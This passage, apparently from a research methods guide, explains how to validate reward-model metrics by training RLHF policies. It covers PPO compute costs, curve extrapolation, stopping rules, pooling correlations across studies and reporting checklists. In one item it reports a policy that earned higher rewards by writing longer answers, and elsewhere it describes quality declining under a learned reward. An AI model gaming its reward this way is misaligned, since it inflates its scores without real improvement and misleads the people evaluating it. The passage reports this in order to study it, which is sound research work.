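Frozen weights are especially dangerous for a validation study because the policy doesn't change, so the reward model seems to have no effect. Checking that the weights changed takes seconds. Haque and colleagues hypothesize that success depends less on the number of parameters than on whether the starting policy already writes fluently and whether the reward model can tell the policy's responses apart. A team can check both before choosing a small policy.

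A smaller policy also saves less compute than its size suggests, because the reward model doesn't shrink with it. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. PPO both runs and trains the policy and a value model, which predicts the reward, on every response, but it only runs the starting policy and the reward model. If the value model is as large as the policy, the total is about 18N + 2M operations per token, where N is the number of parameters in the policy and M is the number in the reward model. With an 8B reward model, cutting the policy from 8B to 1B makes it an eighth of the size but only lowers the total to about a fifth, from 160 to 34 billion operations per token.

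### Shorter runs

Shorter runs work as stand-ins if the policies' learning curves don't cross after the runs stop. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of stable runs closely predicted the scores at 16,000. Leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours made the fits more stable.

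Training with small batches or short responses gave better scores at first, but larger batches and longer responses reached a higher ceiling. A team that compared only the early scores would have chosen the wrong settings, although the fitted curves could show that the order would later reverse. Three runs of the same recipe gave a margin of error of about ±0.02, or two percentage points, for the ceiling. The nine good on-policy reward models in RewardBench 2 produced policies that scored within 1.2 points of one another, so extrapolation with a similar margin couldn't rank them.

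A more basic problem with extrapolating is that quality can peak and then decline when a learned reward model supplies the training signal. Khatri and colleagues' curve levels off but never falls, because their checker only rewards correct answers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a policy trained with a fine-tuned reward model that reasons before judging reached a peak rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the original version of the reward model was at 542. Stopping near the peak would therefore have favored the fine-tuned reward model, even though the original was ahead at step 460. The order doesn't always reverse, since the fine-tuned reward model stayed ahead throughout in the version that gives only a verdict.

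A team that shortens its policy training runs should extend at least four of them to full length, including the runs for the reward models the metric ranks highest and lowest. If the policies rank differently at full length, the shorter runs measure a different outcome from the one the team cares about.

### Stopping rules

A team can save much of its budget by stopping a study that is clearly failing, but it must write down the stopping rule in advance. With the nested designs above, one reasonable rule is to stop after 12 runs if the observed correlation is below 0.13, because the 95% interval then excludes 0.7. This rule would stop the study 2.5% of the time for a metric with a true correlation of 0.7 and 63% of the time for a useless one.

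Stopping early to declare success is riskier. If a team tests for significance at the 5% level after 12 runs and again after 30, its chance of finding a correlation that doesn't exist rises to about 9%. Testing at 2.5% each time keeps that chance below 5%. A team that trains on its favourite lineage first will also have a lopsided sample if it stops early. To avoid this, it can randomise the run order within each stratum and alternate between strata.

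Each run should continue for the planned number of steps unless it meets the collapse rule that the team set in advance. Stopping the policies that look worst halfway through is a sensible way to search for one good policy, but in this kind of study it means the weak policies are measured at an earlier step than the strong ones.

### Pooling published runs

Several groups have already done training runs, so combining their results takes almost no compute. The usual method converts each study's correlation to Fisher's z scale and averages the results, weighting a study of K reward models by K − 3. This assumes that the studies estimate the same correlation, which is doubtful because their pipelines differ.

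For example, Malik and colleagues and *R-Align* compare accuracy on RewardBench 2 with the quality of policies trained by PPO. The correlation is 0.72 across Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models and 0.38 across *R-Align*'s seven. Pooling them gives 0.66, with an interval of 0.32 to 0.85. Without Malik and colleagues' three reward models with flipped labels, their correlation becomes −0.72 and the pooled one −0.51, with an interval of −0.79 to −0.05. Pooling makes the estimate look more precise in both cases but doesn't show whether the three models should be included.

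Raw policy scores are even harder to combine, because each group uses its own tests and starting policy. An analyst should first compare reward models within each study, and only then combine results across studies. This would be easier if every group included a few of the same public reward models. InternLM2-7B, for example, appears in both PPE and *Personalized RewardBench*. With three or four shared models in every study, an analyst could begin to separate the effect of the pipeline from the effect of the sample.

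### What to report

A small study is most useful to others if they can reanalyse and extend it. Its report should include the following:

1. **Every pair of scores.** Give one row per training run, with the reward model's name, base model, training data, size and metric scores, and the policy's outcome to at least one more decimal place than the text uses. *R-Align* leaves out the average for one policy, and its main comparison depends on that policy.
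2. **Failed runs.** List collapses, crashes and runs whose weights didn't change, and state the rule for excluding any of them.
3. **Seeds and software.** Show which runs share a seed and give the numerical precision. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, higher precision in the policy's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger difference than most reward models make.
4. **Tuning effort.** Give the number of settings and checkpoints tried for each reward model, and explain how the team chose among them.
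5. **Intervals.** State the number of independent reward models behind each interval, and whether it covers new reward models, new prompts or both.
6. **Results within groups.** Report the correlation within lineages and data sources next to the pooled one, and the regret from choosing by the metric.
7. **Response length.** In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the policy trained with the 7B reward model tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers, while length stayed much more stable with the 72B one. Benchmark averages alone would hide this.
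8. **Metrics tried.** Count discarded versions as well. Frick and colleagues also tried different ways of combining scores across categories of prompts, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. A reader needs to know how many such combinations they tried to judge that figure.
9. **Compute for each step.** Malik and colleagues report 55,000 GPU-hours in total, of which the 17 PPO runs account for about 13,000. Figures like these let the next team work out how many runs it can afford.
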